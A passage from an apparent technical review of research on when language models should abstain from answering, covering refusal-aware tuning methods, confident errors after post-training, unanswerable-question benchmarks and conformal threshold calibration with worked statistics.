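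How close the errors lie to the threshold depends on σ, and 0.1 may be too low. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's gradual shift from abstaining to answering. To match that curve at 20 points above the model's implicit threshold, the noisy-reading formula needs a σ of about 0.32. A model with that much noise would get 18% of its decisions wrong even 30 points from the threshold, and its errors would be spread over most of the scale. The comparison is loose, because the curve plots decisions against the model's measured confidence. Some of the gradual shift may come from how the model turns confidence into a decision, not from misreading its chances.

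Using the same σ for every question is another simplification. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, show that a constant margin has an odd consequence. Someone glances at an unmarked clock with sixty possible positions. The hand is at 20 and their margin is 5, so all they know is that the hand is between 15 and 25. For all they know, it is at 15, in which case they could rule out everything past 20, or at 25, in which case they could rule out everything before 20. So 20 is the only position they can know they can't rule out. Dutant and Rosenkranz think people know their own limits better than this, and propose margins that widen as the hand gets further from where it seems to be.

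Their puzzle also arises in practice. An engineer might want a model to flag questions that are too close to the threshold to judge. But the edge of the flagged zone is another threshold, and if the noise is the same everywhere, the model will misjudge questions near it as often as it does near the original one.

### Conflicting labels

R-Tuning labels each training question for either an answer or an "I don't know". Researchers studying refusal-aware tuning argue that these labels are unreliable near the boundary between the two and impair what the model learns.

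*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the labels go wrong. The first, called static conflict, happens when a model represents two questions almost identically but gets one right and the other wrong. Training then pushes it to answer one and refuse the other. To measure this, the researchers took each "I don't know" example, found the most similar example that had kept its answer, and counted how often the similarity exceeded 0.97, where 1 means the same direction in the model's internal space. They found many such pairs across several models and datasets.

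Dynamic conflict happens because fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that the model had but wasn't using, which makes some of its refusal labels outdated. To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a short "rehearsal", training it on 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly, then retested it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model's probability for the right option rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its success rate rose on only 12% of the corresponding questions. The MMLU figure includes rises too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one, so it probably overstates how many labels became outdated.

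Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both kinds of conflict:

1. The model answers the training questions, and the researchers record how often it is right and how certain it is. For open questions they take ten attempts and use the similarity of the ten answers as the measure of certainty.
2. They run the rehearsal and measure again.
3. Among the questions with a low success rate, they discard those on which the model improved.
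4. From what remains of that group, they keep the questions on which the model was least certain and relabel them "I don't know". From the questions with a high success rate, they keep those on which it was most certain, with the correct answers.
5. They fine-tune the original model on this selection.

The table compares CRaFT with refusal-aware tuning that uses correctness alone, both applied to Llama 3 8B. The score is the share of right answers minus a penalty for each wrong one. The penalty is the untuned model's ratio of right to wrong answers, so tuning that only made the model refuse at random would score zero.

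| Test set | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| MMLU | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA | Correctness alone | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 21.5 |

CRaFT scored higher than ordinary refusal-aware tuning in all eight combinations of model and test set. Zhu and colleagues designed it to stop models from refusing questions they could answer, but in seven of the eight combinations, models trained with it refused more often and gave fewer right answers. The higher scores came from a larger fall in wrong answers.

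Their results are also mixed on whether similar questions with opposite labels cause the errors. Selecting by certainty alone, without the rehearsal, targets that conflict specifically. For Llama 3, it raised the MMLU score from 20.4 to 27.2 but lowered the TriviaQA score from 18.8 to 12.8.

Step 4 makes the evidence even harder to interpret. CRaFT keeps only the least certain of the wrong answers, which removes the questions on which the model was confidently mistaken. Those questions are the ones that, according to the rival view, cause abstention errors, so we can't simply attribute the improvement to the removal of borderline cases.

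### The gray zone

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a model's internal activations to identify ambiguous examples. In their method, GeoDe, the model first answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers then fit a probe to its activations at the last word of each question, before it starts to answer. The probe is effectively a plane that divides the space of possible activations, with questions the model is expected to get right on one side and questions it is expected to get wrong on the other.

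For an activation vector x, the distance from the plane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the probe. An and colleagues calculate this distance for the remaining training questions and keep the 25% farthest from the plane. They pair each kept question on the "known" side with its correct answer and each one on the "unknown" side with "I don't know". They then train the model on these pairs with ordinary fine-tuning.

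They call the region around the plane a "gray zone" because known and unknown questions overlap there. When they sorted the training questions into ten groups by distance from the plane, the probe's accuracy rose steadily from the nearest group to the farthest. In the nearest group its AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than chance.

The next table gives reliability scores for Llama 3 8B. The score combines how well the tuned model answers questions the original model got right and how well it abstains on questions the original model got wrong. Probe-Tuning, in the middle column, takes its labels from a probe but doesn't filter by distance, so it is the fairest baseline for the filter. All training questions came from TriviaQA.

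| Test set | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning | GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |

The filter accounted for about half of GeoDe's 2.7-point lead over R-Tuning on TriviaQA. It had a larger effect with Qwen3-8B, raising the score from 73.3 to 77.6.

In a further experiment, An and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on different quarters of the training questions, grouped by distance from the plane. The score was 77.6 with the farthest quarter, 74.6 with a middle quarter and 73.2 with the nearest. This ordering fits the idea that the model learns less from examples near the plane. But when they kept only the farthest 6.25% of the questions, the score dropped to 68.1, which they attributed to having too few examples.

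Another filter kept only the questions that the language model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. This is closer to the noisy-reading model, since it removes questions with a middling chance of success. The filter scored 76.2, compared with 75.0 for R-Tuning and 77.6 for GeoDe.

### From training labels to errors in use

Even if ambiguous training examples do harm, the tuned model's errors need not fall on ambiguous questions. Suppose every wrong answer a model released came from a question on which it was confidently mistaken. Cleaner training examples could still raise its reliability score by making it less likely to refuse easy questions. Abstention training can affect questions very unlike the training examples, as it did with the school mathematics problems that Wei and colleagues tried.

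Distance from the plane measures the probe's confidence, which can be high even when the probe is wrong, so it also differs from the distance between p and τ. If the probe places a question far on the "known" side but the model always answers it incorrectly, GeoDe treats the question as a clear example and keeps it with the correct answer as the target, so the model isn't trained to abstain on it.

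We would expect the poor AUROC near the plane even from a good probe. If the probe is well calibrated, the model gets about half of the questions with scores near 0.5 right, and scores that are nearly equal can't rank them. With a threshold of 0.5, it hardly matters whether the model answers these questions or abstains, so the serious errors may happen elsewhere even if the gray zone is real.

A direct test would sort the tuned model's errors on new questions by their distance from the threshold. An and colleagues sort only the probe's performance on training questions this way. Their results with supporting documents report right and wrong answers separately, which at least shows what the filter changed. Without the filter, the tuned model answered 80.3% of the questions, and 16.2% of those answers were wrong. With it, the model answered 60.7%, and 15.2% were wrong, so most of the drop in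 false answers came from answering less. The filter looked better when the probe read the activations after the model had written an answer. The model then answered nearly as many questions with the filter (65.0%) as without it (66.7%), and the share of answers that were wrong fell from 17.8% to 14.2%. This is decent evidence that the filter improved the choice of which questions to answer, but it doesn't show whether the avoided errors were near the threshold.

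The paper follows the probe's estimate through two wrong answers by Qwen3-8B, both given with documents in the prompt. When the model was asked where Latin came from, the estimate started at 0.61, fell to 0.46 after a passage that contained the right answer, and rose to 0.72 after a misleading one. When it was asked who Anakin Skywalker was, the estimate started at 0.98 and ended at 0.59 after a passage about an actor who played him, and the model named the actor. Only the Skywalker estimate ended fairly close to the cut-off of 0.5. Two hand-picked cases can't settle where most errors lie, but in the Latin case a misleading document pushed the estimate up just before the model answered wrongly, which is unlike random noise.

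Another of their results fits the noisy-reading model badly. After GeoDe tuning, Qwen3-8B abstained on 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of questions that contradict common sense, most of which concern familiar things. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 98.2% versus 92.4%. An and colleagues suggest that familiar names give a model an illusion of knowledge. Such an illusion would raise the model's confidence on a whole class of questions, including those it has almost no chance of getting right.

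## The case that the errors that matter are confident ones

If familiar names give a model an illusion of knowledge, as An and colleagues suspect, better judgement near the threshold won't remove the resulting errors. Some researchers think such errors cause most of the harm. A system that abstains below a confidence of 0.70 already withholds the mistakes it makes with low confidence, so it gains little from learning whether its confidence in an answer should be 0.69 or 0.71. The mistakes that reach users include some like question C in the ten-question table, which a system can withhold only by also withholding most of its correct answers.

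### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

The most puzzling confident errors are on questions that the model has already answered correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for them in three steps:

1. The model answers a question six times, once by always taking its most probable next word and five times with some randomness. It counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the answer key.
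2. The researchers ask the question again after a different opening text. In one version the user is a child who needs help with a school project. In another, two students are preparing for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers keep the questions that the model now gets wrong.
3. Among these errors, they count those with a confidence score above a threshold.

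To separate right answers from wrong ones, the researchers chose the threshold that minimized the number of errors above it plus the number of right answers below it. They did this for three scores: the probability of the answer's first word, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model, dataset and score, 10% to 40% of the errors were above the threshold.

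That threshold was not always high. About 20% of the errors made by Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a probability above about 0.5. After instruction tuning, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more.

Some errors will score above the best threshold whenever the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, so the researchers also checked whether the same questions produced confident errors when the prompt's opening changed. For the tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error under at least one of the two openings had one under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 8%. If each confidence reading contained fresh noise, as in the noisy-reading model, a new prompt would seldom reproduce the same confident error. The overlap suggests that the readings are consistently too high for particular questions.

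The prompts with the child and the two students are rather artificial. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with 56 prompts that were more ordinary, such as a request for a clear and accurate answer. Of the errors on questions the models could otherwise answer correctly, 9% to 43% were above the best confidence threshold. In a related test, even asking for accuracy could cause a mistake. Mistral 7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when prompted for replies grounded in facts.

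Six correct replies might not prove that a model knows something, so Simhi and colleagues tested the label by altering the model's activations. They averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then added the difference between the two averages as the model answered. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed all six times. The gap supports the label, although most errors on known questions remained.

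These confident errors are a small share of a model's errors. The six-reply test classed 64.6% of the TriviaQA questions as known to Mistral 7B. The model got about 5% of those wrong with the ordinary prompts, or 3.2% of all the questions. It had failed every attempt on another 31.8%. If it also got those wrong with the ordinary prompts, errors on known questions made up about 9% of its errors. Only 17.6% of these errors on known questions had a high answer probability, so confident errors on known questions were less than 2% of all its errors. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives just under 2%. Neither study counts the confident errors that a model makes because it never learned the answer.

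### Confident errors after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors of both kinds. They compared five base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models that were trained further to act as assistants (post-training). All ten models answered 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

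The base models made between 38 and 104 errors with a score of at least 0.95. The tuned models made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The table gives these counts and three quantities calculated from the paper's figures. Each cell shows the base model's value first, then the tuned model's.

| Model | Errors at 0.95 or above | Coverage at that threshold | Selective risk | Share of all the model's errors |
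|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 11% → 25% | 4% → 25% | 0.9% → 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 9% → 31% | 3% → 26% | 0.4% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 6% → 25% | 3% → 11% | 0.4% → 5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 8% → 24% | 3% → 11% | 0.6% → 5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 13% → 40% | 4% → 23% | 1.0% → 16% |

For Mistral 7B, 97 of the 2,475 answers that passed the threshold were wrong before post-training, and 1,366 of 5,499 were wrong afterwards. Confident errors rose 14-fold, but selective risk, the share of passing answers that were wrong, rose about sixfold because more correct answers passed too. Higher coverage doesn't explain the whole increase in risk. When Huang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring 70% of the tuned model's confident answers, or about 17% of all questions, 21% were still wrong, compared with 4% for the base model at 11% coverage.

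The last column can support either side of the dispute. About 89% of the tuned Mistral's errors had scores below 0.95, so a threshold there would catch most of its errors but would also withhold 5,125 correct answers. Every error still released would be a confident one. Confident errors are therefore a minor problem if we count all the errors a model makes, but the whole problem if we count only those that get past the threshold.

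The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In a second count, Mistral 7B makes 63 confident errors before tuning and 1,630 after. In the matching breakdown by dataset, selective risk rises from 1% to 15%. Accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in the main table but rises from 36% to 48% in the breakdown. Grading mistakes probably don't explain the confident errors, because two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493.

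When Huang and colleagues replaced the chat format with plain prompts, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for the tuned Mistral 7B and from 637 to 108 for the tuned Llama 3 8B, whose base version made 18. The chat format therefore accounts for about half of the increase in confident errors from base to tuned model for Mistral and 85% for Llama, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the model.

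They also tracked Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The base model made 63 confident errors. This rose to 258 after fine-tuning on example replies, to 621 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and to 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Selective risk at a threshold of 0.95 rose over the same stages from 4% to 8%, 12% and then 13%.

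Their explanation concerns the second of these stages. Its training method, direct preference optimization, gives each pair of replies the loss

−log σ(βΔ),

where σ is the logistic function, β is a positive constant, and Δ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by widening the gap, even if the model has no knowledge that would tell it which reply is true.

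To limit this, the researchers capped the gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, or 35% fewer. After one pass, the reduction was only 2%. The model made about 1,615 confident errors before this training began, so the cap mainly prevented new ones. The cap also can't explain why the number of confident errors in Tülu 3 had already quadrupled before preference training started.

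### Why repeated sampling misses them

Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, with moderate randomness, to see if repeated sampling would expose confident errors. In Mistral 7B, 68% of the errors persisted, meaning the model repeated the same false answer. The correct answer appeared in only about 7% of the samples. With more randomness, 44% of the errors persisted, but the correct answer still appeared in only 12% of the samples.

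*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines an error as "self-consistent" if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning.

Repeated sampling fails here because agreement between samples measures much the same thing as answer probability, which is how strongly the model favours one answer. If an answer has four tokens with a mean probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.95⁴, or 0.81, so the model will produce it in about eight in ten attempts whether it is true or false.

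Among confident answers, agreement had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B, barely better than chance. Some of this failure comes from the selection, because answers with a high probability also tend to be ones the model repeats. Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones. The 0.51 is unlikely to hold for all of a tuned model's answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88 on TriviaQA with four small models. Semantic entropy can therefore detect many ordinary errors and still fail on the most confident ones.

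When all the sampled answers agree, semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so the threshold can't be made any stricter. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers to TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had an entropy of exactly zero. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, no entropy score could bring selective risk down to 15% unless the model answered very few questions.

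### Questions with no right answer

A model can also answer confidently when no answer would be right. Suppose someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. Any definite dose is a guess. If we set the chance of a correct answer at zero, the question is as far below the threshold as it can be, and the modest noise considered earlier would almost never lead a model to answer it.

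Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. They distinguish six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion or experience;
- the accompanying information lacks a necessary detail, as with the dog's weight;
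- the user's intention is unclear.

The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, and average recall was almost the same for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, which their training had emphasized. The researchers had deleted the facts before the final question in some of the mathematics problems, and the models often invented the missing facts. When the researchers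 let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but did not abstain more on the unanswerable ones, and on one dataset it abstained less.

The reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, which raised confident errors from 621 to 852 in the count by Huang and colleagues, also reduced abstention in *AbstentionBench*. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, which could explain both results. The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure describes that generation.

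But failure to abstain doesn't always mean confidence. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* records whether a model abstained but not a confidence score for each answer, so we can't tell how many of these answers a confidence threshold would have withheld. A system prompt describing the six scenarios raised recall with little increase in mistaken abstention, which also suggests that the models could recognize some of the questions as unanswerable.

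### Answering a different question

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) propose that a model in this situation answers a question the user didn't ask. For example, it might assume a weight for the dog and then calculate the dose correctly. The model's confidence is high because the arithmetic leaves no room for doubt.

This would explain why confidence scores miss such errors. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of interpreting the question correctly, a 95% chance of answering correctly if it does, and no chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance of being right is 0.50 × 0.95, or about 48%, but a score that measures only confidence in the answer would be near 0.95. Taking more samples wouldn't help if the model misread the question the same way each time.

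Their method, Trace Inversion, tries to detect the misreading:

1. The model writes out its reasoning.
2. A second prompt gives the model only this reasoning and asks it to reconstruct the question.
3. Three separate tests compare the reconstruction with the original question. One measures the similarity of the two texts numerically, another asks the language model to compare them, and a third uses a program that detects unsupported additions.
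4. The system abstains if at least two of the tests find a mismatch.

One question described a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a taxi by phone, and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text didn't contain the answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the question from its own reasoning as one about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable, which invites a stereotyped answer. The numerical comparison didn't detect this small change, but the program that checks for unsupported additions did.

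The researchers tested four models on nine datasets and measured how often each method correctly decided whether to answer or abstain, judged by whether the model's answer was right. Trace Inversion did better than all five rival methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. With gpt-oss-120b, it was correct 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the best rival and 61% for a threshold on answer probability. The rival methods did 14 to 20 percentage points worse on datasets that included unanswerable questions than on other datasets in the same field, while Trace Inversion did 3 to 7 points worse.

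The methods abstained at different rates, so these figures don't show how they would compare at matched coverage. The misreading explanation fits some errors better than others. Mistral seems to have understood the question about the Java Trench but answered it wrongly, so a question reconstructed from its reasoning might match the original perfectly. Trace Inversion also improved results on most of the datasets without unanswerable questions, possibly because confused reasoning is harder to turn back into the question that prompted it.

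### Would a better score catch them?

Much of this evidence is specific to particular models and confidence scores. An error that gets 0.99 on one score could get 0.40 on another, where an ordinary threshold would catch it. Huang and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might make fewer confident errors.

The results so far don't suggest that size alone will help. Qwen3 14B made a larger share of its errors at 0.95 confidence or above than Qwen3 8B. In *HACK*, Gemma 2 27B's errors were about as confident as Gemma 2 9B's, or slightly more so. None of these models is close to the strongest of 2026, for which the question remains open.

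The objection about scores has better evidence. Some of the confidence in *The Alignment Paradox* is bad calibration. About 75% of the tuned Mistral's answers with a score of at least 0.95 were right, so recalibration would lower their scores to about 0.75 on average. A system with a threshold of 0.90 might then withhold nearly all of them. The errors would no longer be far above the threshold, but withholding these answers would also lose about three right ones for each wrong one. To avoid that, the score has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

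Huang and colleagues tried five ways to catch confident errors without retraining the model, including repeated sampling and a threshold on entropy. None removed more than 8.3% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. That requirement is strict, and a system allowed to abstain more often can do better. Dropping the 30% of confident answers with the lowest probabilities removed about 42% of the confident errors for Mistral 7B and 52% for Qwen3 8B, compared with the 30% that dropping the same number at random would have removed.

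A probe of the model's activations separated right answers from wrong ones better. The researchers trained probes on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones, and the best probe on a preference-trained Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.80. As a rough estimate, if the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, withholding the half of the tuned Mistral's confident answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong would lower the error rate from 25% to about 9% among the rest. *HACK* also found that probes caught confident errors on questions the model knew the answer to more reliably than scores based on certainty. Training a probe on extra examples of those errors improved the result.

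Phillips and colleagues tested whether such a probe could make up for the weakness of semantic entropy. For each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they combined the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers with the estimate of a probe that reads the model's activations just before it starts to answer. They used questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and a set of medical exams.

Combining entropy with the probe worked well for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, where many answers had zero entropy. The probe gave different scores to answers that entropy could not separate, and often gave the wrong ones a higher estimated risk. The AUROC rose from 0.84 with entropy alone to 0.91 with both. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve, meaning the area above that of a perfect ranking, fell from 0.094 to 0.046.

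For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.79, but the excess area improved from 0.132 to 0.114. The excess area gives extra weight to confident errors, so the probe may have improved the top of the ranking while making the rest a little worse.

Across all models and datasets, the results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Compared with semantic entropy alone, the combination raised the AUROC in 5 of 12 cases and reduced the excess area in 7. It reduced the excess area on all three datasets for Qwen and Gemma, but on none for Llama. For Ministral on the medical questions, it lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63 and increased the excess area from 0.161 to 0.271.

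Adding a useful second signal shouldn't make a score that much worse, so the problem may be how the researchers combined the two. They fitted the combination on the same 700 questions they had used to train the probe. The probe would look more accurate on those questions than it was, so the combination could have given it too much weight. Each test set also had only about 150 questions, too few to settle the smaller differences.

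## The case for setting the threshold outside the model

A confidence score that misses some errors can still be useful if the operator knows how many it misses. On this view, the model doesn't have to reliably predict when it will be wrong. Instead, the operator applies a threshold to the score outside the model, which is called external selection. In conformal abstention, the operator uses graded examples to set that threshold so that the error rate has a statistically guaranteed upper limit.

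A guarantee on the error rate is separate from the quality of the score. Terven and colleagues distinguish three operations: learning a score, calibrating it and applying a release threshold. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a score may rank errors well without guaranteeing any error rate for the answers it selects. A poor score can still have a valid threshold, although the system may then answer few questions or none.

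### From graded answers to a threshold

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple version of the procedure:

1. Before seeing any results, the operator chooses a target α for the selective risk, a failure probability δ and a list of candidate thresholds. Both α and δ might be 5%.
2. The model answers a set of calibration questions whose correct answers are known. The operator records a confidence score for each answer and grades it right or wrong.
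3. For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the answers that pass it (n) and the wrong ones among them (k).
4. From n and k, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate exceeds with probability at most δ.
5. The operator picks the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than α, because the lowest one lets the system answer the most questions. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on everything.

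The usual bound in step 4 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. It is the largest error rate R at which k or fewer mistakes in n answers would still have a probability of at least δ. With no mistakes, that probability is (1 − R)ⁿ, so a threshold passes if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

With α and δ both at 5%, the condition is 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, the operator needs 59 accepted answers, all correct. If the true error rate were 5% or more, 59 correct answers in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

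The table gives the smallest number of accepted answers needed to certify a selective risk of 5%, which rises with each mistake. The middle column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. The last column applies when the operator tests 20 thresholds and corrects for it by dividing δ by 20.

| Mistakes among accepted answers | One threshold, exact bound | One threshold, Hoeffding bound | Twenty thresholds, exact bound |
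|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 600 | 117 |
| 1 | 93 | 639 | 161 |
| 2 | 124 | 677 | 199 |

To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the system has to do much better than 5% on the calibration questions. Two mistakes are acceptable in 124 answers, an observed error rate of 1.6%. The gap narrows with more data, so ten mistakes are acceptable in 336 answers, a rate of 3.0%.

### Testing many thresholds

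The calculation for a single threshold isn't valid when an operator tests many and picks the best. Suppose an operator tests 20 thresholds, all with a true selective risk just above 5%. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tests actually overlap, because an answer that passes a strict threshold also passes every looser one. This lowers the chance of a false pass, but it can still be well above the 5% that the operator intended.

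*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a problem of multiple hypothesis testing, for which statisticians already had corrections. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds, K. Each bound then fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any fails is at most K × δ/K = δ. If none fails, every threshold that passes meets the target, and the operator can choose any of them.

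The alternative is to test the thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. An operator would normally start with the strictest threshold, work downwards and use the last one that passed. Each test can use the full δ, because the operator can choose a threshold whose true risk is above the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The order must not depend on the calibration results.

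Stopping at the first failure can leave good thresholds untested when a model makes confident errors. Suppose the strictest threshold accepts 59 answers and one of them is wrong. Its bound is above 5%, so testing ends there, even if the next 300 answers are all correct. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 thresholds, a looser threshold that accepted all 359 answers would pass easily. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a compromise in which the operator starts from several points in the order and divides δ among them.

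Testing thresholds in order also requires a sensible starting point. A single correct answer gives an upper bound of 95% on the error rate, so a test that began with only the most confident answer would fail immediately. In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. Their target was a selective risk of 15% with 90% confidence, which 15 correct answers with no errors are enough to meet.

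Which correction works better depends on the problem. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compares them over 300 calibration runs. The Bonferroni correction never certified a rule, while two testing orders fixed on separate data certified one in 23 and 22 runs. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which applies the same methods to false alarms in intensive care, prefers Bonferroni because it doesn't depend on an order and so can't stop before reaching a good threshold.

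### Two different error rates

A claim that a system's error rate is "at most 5%" can mean two things. It may refer to selective risk, which counts only the answers given. Or it may refer to the joint error rate, the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, with abstentions included in the total. The two are related by

joint error rate = coverage × selective risk.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 50 of those wrong. Its joint error rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, so it meets a 5% bound on that measure. But its selective risk is 50/100, or 50%, which means half the answers users receive are wrong.

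Even random abstention can meet a bound on the joint error rate. If a model gets 40% of all questions wrong, releasing one answer in eight at random gives a joint error rate of 0.125 × 40%, or 5%, but the selective risk is still 40%. No threshold on a random score would meet a 5% target for selective risk, so a valid procedure would almost always abstain on everything.

The joint rate suits an operator who wants to limit false answers per thousand questions. It is also easier to control, because lowering the threshold never removes an error already released, so the joint rate never falls as coverage rises. Selective risk can rise or fall. In the ten-question table, it fell when right answers followed the mistake on question C.

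Guarantees also differ in strength. If a guarantee holds "with probability 95%", calibration produces a threshold that misses the target at most 5% of the time. A guarantee "in expectation" only limits the average error rate over possible calibration sets. If half of those sets led to a joint error rate of 3% and the other half to 7%, the average would be 5%, so a guarantee of 5% in expectation would hold even though half of all operators would have a system that exceeded the target.

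### Bounding the joint error rate

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, introduced conformal abstention for language models. Their main method bounds the joint error rate in expectation. With n calibration questions, it chooses the lowest threshold for which

(released errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

In effect, the rule adds one imaginary question that the system answers wrongly. It needs no correction for multiple thresholds, because the joint rate moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. With a target of 5% and no released errors, it needs only 19 calibration questions, while a 95%-confidence guarantee on selective risk needs 59 accepted answers. The experiments match the formula. At the 5% target, the system abstained on every question when it had 15 calibration questions, and on about 36% of questions when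 it had 20.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, on TriviaQA. The model gave an answer, produced ten more samples, and then estimated how many of the ten agreed with the answer, which served as the confidence score. The target was to answer no more than 10% of all questions wrongly. After calibration on 800 questions, the system met this target, abstaining on 65.3% of the test questions and answering 7.1% wrongly. But it answered only 34.7% of the questions, so about 20% of the answers it gave were wrong. With a threshold on answer probability instead, the system abstained less (54.4%), and a smaller share of its answers were wrong (about 14%).

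A third score counted the agreeing samples, from 0 to 10, and with it the system abstained on every question. As with zero semantic entropy, this score had a strictest possible threshold, agreement among all ten samples, and that evidently let through too many errors. With 800 calibration questions, the rule rejects a threshold only if that threshold would let through at least 80 errors. Gemini Pro must therefore have answered about one question in ten wrongly with all ten samples in agreement.

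Agreement was more useful on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. The model often gave long answers to these puzzles. With a target of 5% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 33% of questions when it used the estimated agreement and on 61% when it used answer probability. Both versions kept the joint error rate below 4%.

Later researchers have mostly criticized the choice of error rate. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that anyone can see whether a system has answered, so the useful quantity is the chance that an answer is right when the system gives one. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, call the joint rate, which is the chance that a system answers and is wrong, an "un-normalized surrogate"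 of selective risk.

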